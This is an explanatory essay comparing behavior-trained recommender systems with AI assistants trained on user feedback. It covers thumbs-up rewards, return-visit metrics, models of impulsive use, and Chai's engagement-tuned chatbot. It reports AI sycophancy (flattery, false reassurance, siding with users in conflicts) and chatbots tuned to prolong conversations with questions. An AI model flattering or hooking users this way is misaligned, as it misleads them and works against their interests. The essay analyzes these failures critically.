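# Does the critique of behavior-only recommender systems apply to AI assistants trained on user feedback?

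## What the critique says, and what user feedback to an assistant consists of

A recommender system is software that selects a few films, songs, products or posts from a large collection to show a particular person. Streaming services, online shops and social networks depend on these systems, most of which learn from users' behavior, such as what they click, how long they watch, what they buy and whether they come back the next day. Some researchers in the field object that people's behavior does not establish what they value, so a recommender can become very good at reinforcing habits its users would rather lose.

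AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT write answers instead of picking items, but their developers also collect user reactions, much as streaming services do. The developers use these reactions to train new versions and to decide which version to release. Some reactions resemble clicks and viewing time, such as the length of a conversation or a return visit. Others are opinions that users give on purpose, with a thumbs-up button or a heart emoji. Whether the critique of recommenders also applies to assistants may therefore depend on the kind of reaction and how the developer uses it.

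### Behavior and stated preference in recommender systems

Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) present the objection in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, a four-page argument with no new experiment. They begin by distinguishing two kinds of data. Expressed preferences are judgments users give deliberately, such as ratings and survey answers. Behavioral data, also called implicit feedback, are a by-product of use, such as clicks, purchases and hours of viewing.

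Early recommenders relied mostly on ratings. By 2016, developers relied so heavily on user behavior that Ekstrand and Willemsen called the dominant approach behaviorism. Developers preferred clicks to ratings as input. They judged new algorithms by A/B tests instead of surveys. An A/B test gives random groups of users different versions and compares what the groups do. When a user's stated preference conflicted with their behavior, developers went with the behavior.

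Recommender systems rely on behavior for good reasons. Behavioral data are plentiful, because people produce them without having to rate anything, and they predict future behavior well. Recommendations based on them often get a better response, and the actions that A/B tests count, such as purchases, soon bring in revenue. Ekstrand and Willemsen cite Xavier Amatriain, who judged from his experience at Netflix and elsewhere that implicit signals are "almost always" better than explicit ones. They accept that behavioral data work better for many existing film and shopping services, but they focus on the exceptions.

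The critique's central example comes from a 2014 keynote to recommender researchers by Neil Hunt, then Netflix's chief product officer. Netflix relied heavily on one measure, whether people were watching. One subscriber might spend a weekend on a series and be glad of it, while another watches for the same number of hours and neglects things that matter more to him. Netflix's records of the two are identical, so nobody can tell from hours watched whether a person is getting value from the service or is addicted to it. A change to the algorithm that increases viewing therefore counts as an improvement, whichever subscriber watches more.

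The example raises a more general question about why people say one thing and do another. Ekstrand and Willemsen give two readings. The user who says he likes documentaries but watches comedies may misunderstand his own desires and actually enjoy comedies more, in which case a system that ignores what he says will serve him well. Or he may be dissatisfied with what he does and want to change it, in which case recommendations based on his past choices will reinforce the behavior he wants to stop. His viewing history would be the same in both cases. A developer who always trusts behavior over stated preferences in effect assumes the first reading, which favors the system, for every user without asking any of them.

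In *On Evaluating Session-Based Recommendation with Implicit Feedback* (2021), Diaz, a researcher at Google, cites experiments in which people who chose a film days ahead leaned toward "highbrow" titles, while those who chose on the day of viewing leaned toward "lowbrow" ones. Food choices shift in a similar way when the meal is at hand. He also gives causes unrelated to weakness of will: viewers see only a few items, mostly from the top of the list, a striking thumbnail attracts attention, and the next video starts by itself and is logged as a choice. Yet Diaz warns against trusting foresight too far, because what people plan in advance is sometimes mistaken. Someone who plans a week of healthy dinners, for example, may forget how tired he will be on Thursday.

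Ekstrand and Willemsen's example of a system that takes the dissatisfied user seriously is an energy-saving recommender that Willemsen had built with colleagues. It ranks measures by difficulty, with switching off the lights far below buying an efficient washing machine. It then places the user on the same scale and suggests measures within reach. Such a system can use past behavior to work out where the user is on the scale, but the direction to move in has to come from another source, most obviously the user.

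Ekstrand and Willemsen also make an argument from values, which would hold even if behavior predicted satisfaction perfectly. Someone has to choose each measure of success, and that choice involves a judgment about what a good recommendation is. They borrow the idea of reciprocity from Ursula Franklin, who wrote on technology and society. Without some give and take, users can only accept or refuse what a company gives them. They mention that Twitter's move from a chronological to an algorithmic timeline angered many vocal users, partly because the company seemed not to know how they used the service.

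The paper objects to relying on behavior alone, a milder position than its title suggests. It calls behavioral data valuable and welcomes A/B tests as an advance on designers' untested hunches. It admits that users may not know what they want until someone shows them an idea, that product design needs expert judgment, and that a badly planned user study teaches little. It proposes adding users' expressed wishes as "a third leg" of design.

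For the purpose of testing it elsewhere, the argument comes down to four claims:

1. Behavior does not show what users value.
2. A system that learns from behavior strengthens habits, including those that users want to change.
3. A/B tests that measure behavior cannot detect this.
4. Users should have a say in the system's goals.

The claims are not equally well supported. Ekstrand and Willemsen argue that behavior-only recommenders strengthen unwanted habits, but they do not measure this. They say only that A/B tests often do little to explain why users acted as they did. The stronger claim in the list follows from the Netflix example, because a test that counts viewing will score a rise in compulsive viewing as a success. The demand that users have a say in the goals is partly moral, so no experiment alone could settle it. The other three claims are factual, and they may be true of one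 signal and false of another.

### How an assistant learns, and where its users come in

The large language model behind an AI assistant first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, and then needs further training to become an assistant. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's procedure for this further training. Engineers start with supervised learning, in which they train the model to produce responses similar to ideal ones written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

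The scores combine several reward signals, which measure whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it complies with the company's written rules for the model's behavior, and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, and OpenAI says that the choice of signals and weights shapes the model's behavior.

Giving more weight to user approval can lead an assistant to favor flattery, even if nobody decided to reward it. Suppose a user shows the assistant a weak business plan. In this invented example, a frank answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for its chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy has a weight of 0.9 and the thumbs-up a weight of 0.1, the frank answer wins by 0.84 to 0.54. With equal weights, the same scores make the flattering answer win by 0.70 to 0.60. AI researchers call the result sycophancy, which means telling users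 what pleases them even when this is less accurate or against their interests.

Training requires far more scores than people could supply by hand, so companies usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. In the established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The reward model learns to give each response a score r such that the probability of an annotator preferring response A to response B is

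P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two responses with equal scores should each be preferred half the time, while a two-point lead for response A means it should be preferred in about 88 percent of comparisons. The person giving the feedback is normally an employee or contractor working from guidelines, and seldom someone who needed the answer.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) object that annotators apply preferences defined by researchers, and that everyday users may have different priorities. They propose learning from users' own reactions instead. Since users normally react to one response rather than comparing two, their reward model estimates the probability that a response will receive a positive reaction. Their reasoning is close to the recommender critics' fourth claim, that the people who use a system should have more influence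 on its aims than the experts who build it. Training on user feedback can therefore look like a remedy for Ekstrand and Willemsen's complaint, and its proponents largely present it that way.

User feedback enters at three points and serves a different purpose at each. As a training reward, it changes the model directly. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to its reward signals for the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days because the model had become sycophantic. According to a Wall Street Journal article that ziyunli quotes in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to earlier training on head-to-head comparisons, in which ChatGPT showed people two responses and recorded their preference, millions of times a day. Behavior can serve as a reward too. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes a router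 that decides whether a fast or a slower model handles a request, which the company trains continuously on signals that include when users switch models.

The second way user feedback enters is through A/B tests. Before a release, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025. A company uses an A/B test to choose among a handful of finished versions, and the test doesn't itself train the model. Its influence is therefore much blunter than that of thousands of training steps, but a company that regularly releases the version with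 the most return visits will still move its product toward bringing users back over a series of updates.

Finally, a company can set user numbers as a target for its staff. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an internal memo from October 2025 with the goal of raising ChatGPT's daily active users by 5 percent before the end of the year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says the company also missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. Such targets affect the model only through people, by influencing what engineers try and which test results persuade managers, and this influence is hard to trace from outside. It can also extend to training. According to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wanted "better use of user signals" when he called on the company to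 improve ChatGPT.

### Which signals are expressed and which are behavioral

Most of these signals fit easily into the 2016 distinction between expressed and behavioral signals. An expressed signal is a judgment the user gives on purpose, and a behavioral signal is something the company records from use without asking.

| Signal | Kind | What a high count could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | Expressed | The answer was good, or it was pleasant to read |
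| Emoji reaction, such as a heart | Expressed | Approval of the answer, thanks, or affection |
| Choice between two answers side by side | Expressed | One answer was better, or it only looked better |
| Retry (a request for another answer to the same prompt) | Behavioral | The answers were poor, or the user wanted variety |
| Conversation length | Behavioral | The exchange was absorbing, or the problem remained unsolved |
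| Return visits | Behavioral | The assistant was useful, or the user had formed a habit |

Han and colleagues call heart reactions "implicit" feedback, a term that recommender researchers reserve for behavior. But a user of Meta's assistant has to press and hold a response and then select the heart, so the reaction is a deliberate judgment and belongs with ratings under Ekstrand and Willemsen's definition. Some other signals that Han and colleagues say a company might train on are clearly behavioral, such as whether the user continues the conversation or returns the next day. The sentiment of the user's next message, also on their list, is harder to classify. Somebody who types "thanks, that fixed it" has expressed a judgment, but only in passing and to the assistant, so the company has to infer a rating from it.

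Return visits deserve particular suspicion because companies put so much weight on them. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI distances itself from time spent and clicks as measures of success, and says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because a return shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Netflix could make the same claim about its viewers, yet a person who returns each evening on impulse, against his own considered wishes, produces the same record as a person who returns each day with a new problem to solve.

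A thumbs-up is an expressed preference, the kind of evidence the critics wanted recommenders to use more. Ratings come first in the 2016 paper's list of such preferences, so by the letter of that paper, a company that trains on thumbs is listening to users. The claim that behavior does not show what users value is not an objection to this training. The critique therefore does not carry over directly from recommenders to assistants, and anyone who objects to thumbs-up training needs a further argument.

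Such an argument could start from when the user gives the rating. People usually rate a film after watching it, but a user who gives a thumbs-up to advice on confronting a difficult manager does so before the confrontation, when he knows only how the advice reads. Although he expresses the rating himself, it is a reaction in the moment and may differ from his reflective judgment, the assessment he would make after thinking it over or seeing the consequences. Ekstrand and Willemsen wanted to know whether people are satisfied with their choices "both in short term as well as in the longer term", and a rating given right after an answer can measure only short-term satisfaction. The user also has limited say, because he votes on one answer while the company decides whether to use the votes in training and how much weight to give them.

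### Where assistants differ from recommenders

Even when user feedback is purely behavioral, an assistant differs from a recommender system in at least three ways that could weaken or strengthen the critique.

In Diaz's formal description, a recommender ranks a fixed set of items, so training it for clicks can only move the most clickable items to the top. An assistant writes its output, so training can produce whatever wording raises the score, including praise or false reassurance composed for one person's situation, which no catalogue would contain. People who make videos and headlines also adapt their work to what a recommender promotes, but they do so slowly and for an audience rather than one person. Some of the distortions Diaz lists are smaller for assistants, since a single answer has no thumbnail or rank. The shortage of alternatives remains, because most users see one answer and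 cannot compare it with the better one that the assistant failed to write.

An assistant's answers can also change the judgment of the user who rates them. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) reports on research by Myra Cheng of Stanford University and her colleagues, who took posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and strangers decide who was in the wrong. When the forum had blamed the person posting, 11 AI models took that person's side 51 percent of the time. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either an affirming or a non-affirming AI. People trusted and preferred the affirming AI, and talking to it left them less inclined to apologize or take responsibility. If that holds generally, a high rating is poor evidence that an answer was good, because the answer has changed the standard by which the user rates it. Recommenders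 also influence taste, but they don't tell users that they were right in a personal conflict. The effect may be strongest in such conflicts, though, because some other answers are easier to check. A programmer will find out that code doesn't run even if the assistant praised it.

The remaining difference favors the assistant. Ekstrand and Willemsen asked what kind of interface could draw out a user's goals, and treated this as an open research problem. Users of an assistant state their goals in plain language every time they type a request. OpenAI's examples include a person who wants to prepare for a tough conversation with a boss and another who wants to understand some lab results. The assistant therefore has less need to guess from clicks, and a user who wants to break a habit can ask it for help. But a request still expresses what the user wants at that moment. Someone who asks for reassurance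 at midnight has stated a goal clearly, and unless he has also told the assistant that he meant to stop asking, it can't take that into account.

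## Why conversation length and return visits are ambiguous: a model of a divided user

Neil Hunt's two Netflix subscribers watched for the same number of hours, but only one was glad of it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of such cases. It describes a user whose impulses conflict with his considered wishes, with formulas for how long he stays and how much he gains. The formulas show when a longer session means a happier user and when it means a less happy one.

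Kleinberg and colleagues assume a company that tries to make its users as happy as possible but can observe only their behavior. They compare it to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away. The harm in this model comes from misreading behavior, so it could occur without a profit motive, although a profit motive could make it worse.

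### Who decides whether the session goes on

The user sees a stream of items, such as posts or videos. For an assistant, the nearest equivalent of an item is one turn, meaning a user message and the reply. Two decision-makers inside the user decide whether he continues. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item he has just seen. System 2 looks ahead and weighs the session against other uses of his time. Kleinberg and colleagues treat System 2's preferences as the user's real ones, so their measure of welfare excludes pleasure that System 2 doesn't value.

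The model has four quantities:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to System 2, for as long as System 2 is interested.
- W is the value of what the user could have done elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that System 2 still wants more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's span.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to System 1. They call this moreishness, after the wish for just one more chip.

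If an item appeals to System 1, the user goes on to the next without considering whether to leave. Otherwise System 2 takes over, and the user stays only if still interested. The user also relies on System 2 to decide whether to open the service at all, allowing for the time they expect to lose to System 1.

A session therefore has two parts. The first lasts until System 2 is done, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of them brings a net gain of v̄ − W. The second lasts for as long as System 1 keeps the user there. It averages p/(1 − p) items, and each costs him W, because he gets nothing from it and could have been elsewhere. Adding the two parts gives

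expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the second formula is negative, the user stays away, and both his session length and his welfare are zero. When p is zero and v̄ is fixed, a longer session means higher welfare. When p is above zero, a session can be long because q is high or because p is high, and the company sees only the total length.

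### Two assistants with ten-turn sessions

In an invented example, two assistants offer turns of the same average value, v̄ = 2, to users whose time is worth W = 1 per turn.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| q | 7/8 | 1/2 |
| p | 2/3 | 8/9 |
| Turns the user wants, 1/(1 − q) | 8 | 2 |
| Extra turns on impulse, p/(1 − p) | 2 | 8 |
| Average session length | 10 | 10 |
| Net welfare per session | 8 − 2 = +6 | 2 − 8 = −6 |

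An A/B test that counts turns would score the two assistants as equal, even though, compared with having no session, a session with A leaves the user better off and a session with B leaves him worse off.

Assistant B can cause a loss of 6 only if the user misjudges the visit, as a newcomer easily might, or enters the session without choosing to. A user who foresaw the loss would not open the assistant, and its sessions would have a length of zero. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss the second possibility for videos that friends share on other sites, where System 2 cannot refuse. An assistant that opens by itself inside a messaging app or a shopping site could reach people in the same way.

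Foresight protects users less than this might suggest. Suppose the developer of assistant A starts with p at zero and raises it in small steps, keeping each change that lengthens sessions. The average session grows from 8 turns to 16, while the user's net welfare falls from 8 to zero. His welfare reaches zero at p = 8/9, and he stops coming if p rises any further. The developer would see a run of successful tests before the user suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this sudden departure to an addict going "cold turkey". They prove that when a company can change only p, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero welfare.

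In a more realistic variant, content that appeals more to impulse is also somewhat more valuable to System 2. Welfare can then rise at first as sessions get longer before it falls, though the longest sessions still give the user no benefit. The model therefore does not justify rejecting every change that makes an assistant more engaging. It supports the critique's first claim, that behavior does not show what users value, when session length is the only behavior considered.

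### How well the model fits a chat session

The model suits chat in one important respect, because System 2's goal can be completed. Someone who wanted a recipe has it after a turn or two, and any further turns either serve a new purpose or belong to the second part of the session.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that there are two reasons why the longest sessions may not be the best ones. One is impulse. The other is that the content takes longer to give the user what he came for, like a series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Suppose a solved problem is worth 10 to the user and his time is again worth 1 per turn. An assistant that typically needs two turns leaves him 8 ahead, and one that spreads the same help over eight turns leaves him 2 ahead. System 1 plays no part in this example. Slow help may be a more common problem than impulse for assistants,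 whose users often arrive with a task, and it gives a precise meaning to OpenAI's remark that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked.

Session length is a fairly safe guide to a session's value to the user if no content is very moreish (tempting users to continue) and all of it is roughly equally valuable. The second condition rarely holds for an assistant. A user may spend four turns clarifying a question before getting an answer in the fifth, and a programmer may reject nine attempted fixes before keeping the tenth.

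Other assumptions in the model fit chat badly. Kleinberg and colleagues treat items as independent draws from a fixed supply, whereas each turn in a chat depends on earlier turns and on what the user asks. They also analyze a version in which each item is worth less than the last, and users behave in much the same way as in the original model. That version is closer to a long conversation on one subject, but it still leaves out how the user steers the conversation.

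The rule for System 1 describes a video feed better than a chat, because the next video starts by itself, while a chat continues only if the user writes something. In an extension of the model where the user must choose each item from a menu, choosing interrupts System 1, although a tempting preview can restart it. Typing a question may also interrupt an impulse. An assistant that ends its answers with an offer the user can accept by typing "yes" removes most of that interruption.

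The model also leaves out habit. Its users don't change with repeated use, and Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish moreishness from addiction, in which past use changes what a person later gets from the product. This may be the model's most serious omission when applied to an assistant that someone talks to every night.

### Evidence that could separate the two assistants

The critique's third claim was that A/B tests on behavior cannot detect when a system strengthens unwanted habits. Kleinberg and colleagues agree that this is true of tests that measure only session length, but they describe several additions that would help.

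The most direct method is to ask a sample of users how satisfied they are after a session and compare their answers with session length. In the illustration above, the model's formulas give a net gain of 1 for single-turn sessions with either assistant. For sessions of exactly ten turns, they give an average net gain of about 5 with assistant A and an average net loss of about 5.5 with assistant B. Satisfaction that falls as sessions lengthen is therefore a warning, and a company could detect this pattern with far fewer survey answers than it would need for training. The method works only if people judge the session accurately when it ends. In Myra Cheng's experiments, people preferred the AI that took their side in a conflict, so users might report being satisfied with assistant B if it kept them there by agreeing with them.

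A company could instead ask users how long they had meant to stay. Users of assistant A wanted eight turns and took ten, while users of B wanted two. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against making the gap between intended and actual use a target, because the gap is also zero for people who avoid the service altogether.

Some checks don't require asking users anything. If a feed suggests taking a break, users who are still interested will mostly carry on, and those staying only on impulse will tend to leave. Many departures right after the suggestion would indicate that the content is moreish. A developer could run the same experiment in a chat by adding a reminder after, say, the tenth turn. An A/B test can therefore detect the problem from behavior, provided its designers already have a theory of what the behavior means.

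Companies can also count how many people visit. In the model, a change that drives some users away but lengthens the sessions of those who stay suggests high moreishness and low value. This reasoning, which assumes that System 2 decides whether to visit, is also why return visits are treated as a better signal than time spent.

### The case for return visits

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), all then working at Meta, develop that idea into a method for recommender systems. They accept that session data mix impulse with considered choice. People also return on impulse, for example to check for notifications. But Agarwal and colleagues expect the pull of an impulsive session to fade quickly, while a useful session keeps bringing the user back. If so, the timing of later visits could show whether the earlier session was impulsive or useful.

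They express this with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Seismologists use such models for earthquakes and their aftershocks. The rate at which a user opens the service at time t is

rate(t) = μ + Σ [ α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − s)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − s)) ],

where the sum runs over all his earlier visits, each at its own time s. The constant μ is the rate at which he would visit anyway. For each past session, α₁ is the average number of extra visits it triggers through impulse and α₂ the number it triggers through usefulness. Both depend on the items he saw in that session. β₁ and β₂ are the speeds at which the two effects fade.

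The method searches for the values that make the record of visits, and of the items shown at each, most probable. This gives each user two profiles, one of what tempts them and one of what is useful to them, and the recommender can rank items by the second alone. Agarwal and colleagues prove that with enough data the estimates approach the true values.

Accurate estimates of the two profiles depend on β₁ being larger than β₂, so that impulse fades faster than usefulness. In the main simulations β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, so one unit of time after a session, the pull of impulse has fallen to about 2 percent of its initial strength and the pull of usefulness to about 37 percent. When Agarwal and colleagues made the two speeds equal, the estimates of both profiles became very inaccurate, because the two kinds of return looked alike.

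The method has not been tested on real people. Agarwal and colleagues generated artificial visits from their own model and showed that the method could recover the profiles they had put in. Ranking by the estimated useful profile achieved the highest utility possible in the simulation, whereas ranking by a mixture of temptation and usefulness did much worse as soon as the two conflicted. This confirms that the mathematics works if people behave as the model assumes. The method also needed a lot of data. To test the effect of the fading speeds, they used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single simulated user. Someone who opens an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions. They suggest pooling the records of similar users, which would provide more data but assumes that the company already knows which users are similar.

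The assumption about fading is weakest for the users critics worry about most. Habit can bring them back after any benefit has ended, however the last session went. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive use. They expect return visits to be, on average, a better guide than engagement, and cite evidence that usefulness and retention go together. One of the two works they cite is a 2015 paper on Netflix's recommender that Neil Hunt co-wrote. A month-long trial of assistants, discussed later, found a gap between how much people liked an assistant and how much they wanted to use it.

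Two further assumptions are harder to accept for assistants than for video feeds. In the formula, a session can only add to later visits or leave them unchanged. An assistant that teaches someone to write his own spreadsheet formulas may reduce his visits because it was useful, and the method would score that session as worthless. The proofs also require that what a user sees in a session does not depend on when he visited before. A recommender can arrange that, at least for an experiment, but in a chat the user chooses the subject, often a task he left unfinished on his last visit.

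*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2022) links visits to value differently. In its model, the user visits more often when recommendations are good enough, but extended use depletes his interest. Visits can therefore fall because the user has had too much of something good, and a company that attributes every fall to poor quality may respond with more of what wore him out.

None of this supports the simple count of returning users that companies usually report. Agarwal and colleagues rely on the timing of returns and the content of earlier sessions, and they warn that a company could raise its daily active users by making each session more gripping. OpenAI had an internal goal for daily users. The same doubt applies to the retention data published by Chai, the companion app discussed in the next section.

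### What it costs a user to teach the system

A user who dislikes what a system gives him could try to correct it by ignoring what he doesn't want more of. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates when this is worth the effort. The paper is purely theoretical, but it covers chatbots as well as media platforms. One of its examples is a therapy chatbot with an affirming mode, which keeps people talking by validating their feelings even if this delays their progress. Another is an engineer who wants a quick answer from a chatbot that also serves students, who benefit from long conversations.

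This model divides the user slightly differently from the earlier one. System 2 decides whether to engage with what the system offers, and System 1 decides for how long. The system maximizes engagement and infers the user's type from what he accepts and refuses. If he always accepts the tempting option, the system gains nothing by offering anything else. To change that, he must refuse often enough to make the tempting option produce less engagement than the alternative, and each time he refuses, he gives up whatever he would have got from it.

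Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an affirming mode holds a user for 20 turns and is worth 8 to him, while a direct mode holds him for 10 turns and is worth 10. He must accept the affirming mode less than half the time, because at exactly half it would produce as many turns on average as the direct mode. If people who prefer the direct mode are common enough, their readiness to refuse already persuades the system to offer it first. If they are rare, refusing pays only for someone who looks far enough ahead. Shirali measures this by the number of future interactions the user takes into account, which must exceed

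value of the better option / (value of the better option − value of the tempting one).

Here that is 10/(10 − 8), or 5 interactions. If the affirming mode were worth 9, it would be 10 interactions. A user less patient than this does best, by his own short-sighted standard, to accept everything, and the system never learns that he wanted something else. This gives the critique's second claim a mechanism, since the system offers the user more of the same because he keeps accepting it.

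Shirali's remedy is a signal that takes a little effort and brings the user no direct benefit, such as an extra click. The user can then sometimes accept what he is offered and still show that he would prefer something else. If the click lowers his payoff by 0.5, the required horizon in the example falls from 5 interactions to 3.25. The click helps less when the temptation is greater. If the affirming mode held him for 80 turns instead of 20, the same click would reduce the horizon only to 4.75.

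An assistant's user can object more easily, by typing "just give me the answer". Shirali's system records only whether the user engaged and, in the second version, whether he clicked, not what he says. A typed instruction can get the user what he wants in one conversation, but a developer who sets the default for everyone by comparing session lengths may never consider it. A lone user also has less power over that default than the calculation implies, because Shirali treats all users with the same interests as a single player. In practice, each user would lose something by refusing, while the benefit would depend on what the others did.

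The extra click resembles a thumbs-down, and the result gives some formal support to Ekstrand and Willemsen's wish to supplement behavioral data with expressed preferences. But Shirali assumes that only System 2 decides whether to click. System 1 can also use a real feedback button, so a thumbs-up may reflect an impulse.

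## Chai: a companion app tuned for longer conversations

Chai is a mobile app where people chat with AI characters that play friends, mentors or fictional figures. Its developer, Chai Research, improved the chatbot much as a streaming service improves its recommendations, by learning from what users did and keeping the changes that made them stay longer. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They trained the system on several signals separately and measured both conversation length and return visits, so their results show whether the two rise together among real users, which could not be determined from the models of a divided user.

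### How Chai turned use into a score

Paid annotators are slow and expensive, and they may find it hard to judge how engaging a response is. Irvine and colleagues therefore took their labels from records of use. Each chatbot response got a 1 if it counted as engaging and a 0 if it didn't, under one of three rules:

- Continuation: the response gets a 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after it. In a conversation with six responses and K = 2, the first four get a 1 and the last two a 0.
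- No retry: the response gets a 1 unless the user pressed a button to have the chatbot write it again.
- Stars: the app asks users to rate 5 percent of responses from one to four stars, and a response gets a 1 if it reaches a chosen number of stars.

Continuation and retries are behavioral signals, while stars are an expressed one.

Chai then trained GPT-2, an old and small language model, as a reward model to predict the label from the response and the conversation before it. GPT-2's smallest version has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about a fiftieth as many as the chatbot. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model that Chai had trained further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland.

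For each user message, the chatbot wrote four candidate responses, the reward model scored them, and the user saw only the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-N sampling, here with N = 4. The system resembled a recommender choosing from a catalogue of four newly written items. The chatbot did not learn from the scores, so the system could only favor tendencies the chatbot already had. Reinforcement learning, which Irvine and colleagues describe as a later step, would change what the chatbot writes.

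The continuation rule favors replies that keep the user writing. In an invented example, a user writes that he has had a bad day and is tired. One candidate reply is "Good night, I hope tomorrow goes better," and another is "What did your boss say?" People seldom send two more messages after a good-night wish, so the reward model gives it a low score, even if the user would have welcomed it, and he gets the question. According to the summary of MLST's *Blurring Reality*, a podcast episode that Chai paid for, chatbots trained to maximize engagement start to end every message with a question.

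### Longer conversations and returning users

Chai ran two kinds of A/B test. The short test followed random groups of users for 12 hours, or longer if a group had produced fewer than 20,000 sessions. Chai then compared each group's average conversation length with that of users whose chatbot had no reward model. If a new version beat the previous best, Chai ran a longer test, giving the new version to at least 10,000 new users and comparing them for 30 days with a control group of the same size.

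A small reward model chose among four responses from the chatbot, without changing how the chatbot wrote them. Trained on 24 million responses labeled by whether the user continued the conversation, it raised average conversation length by about 50 percent. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to that gain.

Irvine and colleagues then compared three reward models over 30 days, each with its own group of new users. One predicted whether the user would continue, another whether the user would not retry, and the third whether the user would continue without retrying. The table shows the change in each measure relative to having no reward model.

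| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, and the study does not report the underlying retention rates. If 10 in 100 users of a chatbot without a reward model had still been active after 30 days, a 30.3 percent gain would raise that to about 13 in 100.

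The continuation version lengthened conversations the most but brought back the fewest additional users. A developer who relied on the 12-hour test would have kept it and rejected the no-retry version, which raised retention twice as much. Checking the retry rate would not have corrected the mistake, because the continuation version also reduced retries the most, slightly more than the version trained to avoid them.

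Behavioral signals can therefore conflict with one another as well as with what people say. A company that learns from behavior still has to decide which behavior counts, and it can't make that decision from usage data alone.

Each retention figure has a margin of about 4.5 points either way. If these margins are standard errors, the gap between the continuation and no-retry versions is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real. The gap between the no-retry version and the combined one could easily be due to chance. The results come from a single company, and the published text reads like a draft, with "X%" in places where a number should be.

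Irvine and colleagues do not explain why avoiding retries improved retention more. Perhaps a retry is closer to a judgment of quality, since the user has rejected a particular response, whereas people keep typing for many reasons. For example, a question at the end of a message may prolong a conversation without giving the user a reason to return.

The measure of length also excludes the longest conversations, which a critic would most want to examine. Half of the 531,044 conversations that Chai recorded for 25 October 2022 had ten messages or fewer, but 0.1 percent, or roughly 500, had more than 5,000. With such extreme values, the average is unstable however many conversations one collects. Irvine and colleagues solved this by averaging only conversations of up to 100 messages. This is statistically sensible, but it leaves out the people most likely to have lost control of their use. It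 also means that a conversation that grows from 90 messages to 110 drops out of the average.

### What the star ratings added

Users gave the maximum of four stars in 84.3 percent of ratings and a single star in 1.6 percent. With so many four-star ratings, a top rating did little to distinguish better responses from worse ones. A reward model trained to predict four stars raised conversation length by only 1.2 percent, which is within the margin of error. A model trained to predict at least two stars raised it by 8.7 percent, and one trained to predict at least three raised it by 9.8 percent. The useful information was in the low ratings, and this may also be true of other ratings that are mostly positive.

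Star ratings are explicit feedback, but Chai still judged them by their effect on behavior, specifically whether they made conversations longer. It published no retention result for them.

Apart from these star ratings, the study did not measure whether users benefited. Nobody asked users whether they were glad of the time they had spent, felt less lonely, or had meant to stop earlier. The 30 percent gain in retention could have come from contented people or from people who were neglecting their lives. The results support the claim that behavior does not show what users value, but leave open whether training on behavior strengthened habits that users wanted to change.

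### Long sessions and frequent sessions at Microsoft's Zo

Zo was a chatbot with the personality of a 21-year-old woman that Microsoft ran on messaging platforms from late 2016 to early 2019. In *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, Brinkman and Grudin (2024) analyzed the complete chat logs of 2,000 Zo users. They counted a session as over when the user was silent for more than 30 minutes. The 10% of users with the longest sessions had fewer sessions than average, and the 10% with the most sessions had shorter sessions than average.

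This is a correlation, and people who like long chats may differ from frequent visitors in many ways. Brinkman and Grudin connect it to Zo's lack of memory, since people who had confided in Zo found a day later that it remembered nothing. The Chai comparison is stronger evidence because it assigned users at random, but both studies suggest that a long conversation is a poor predictor of return visits.

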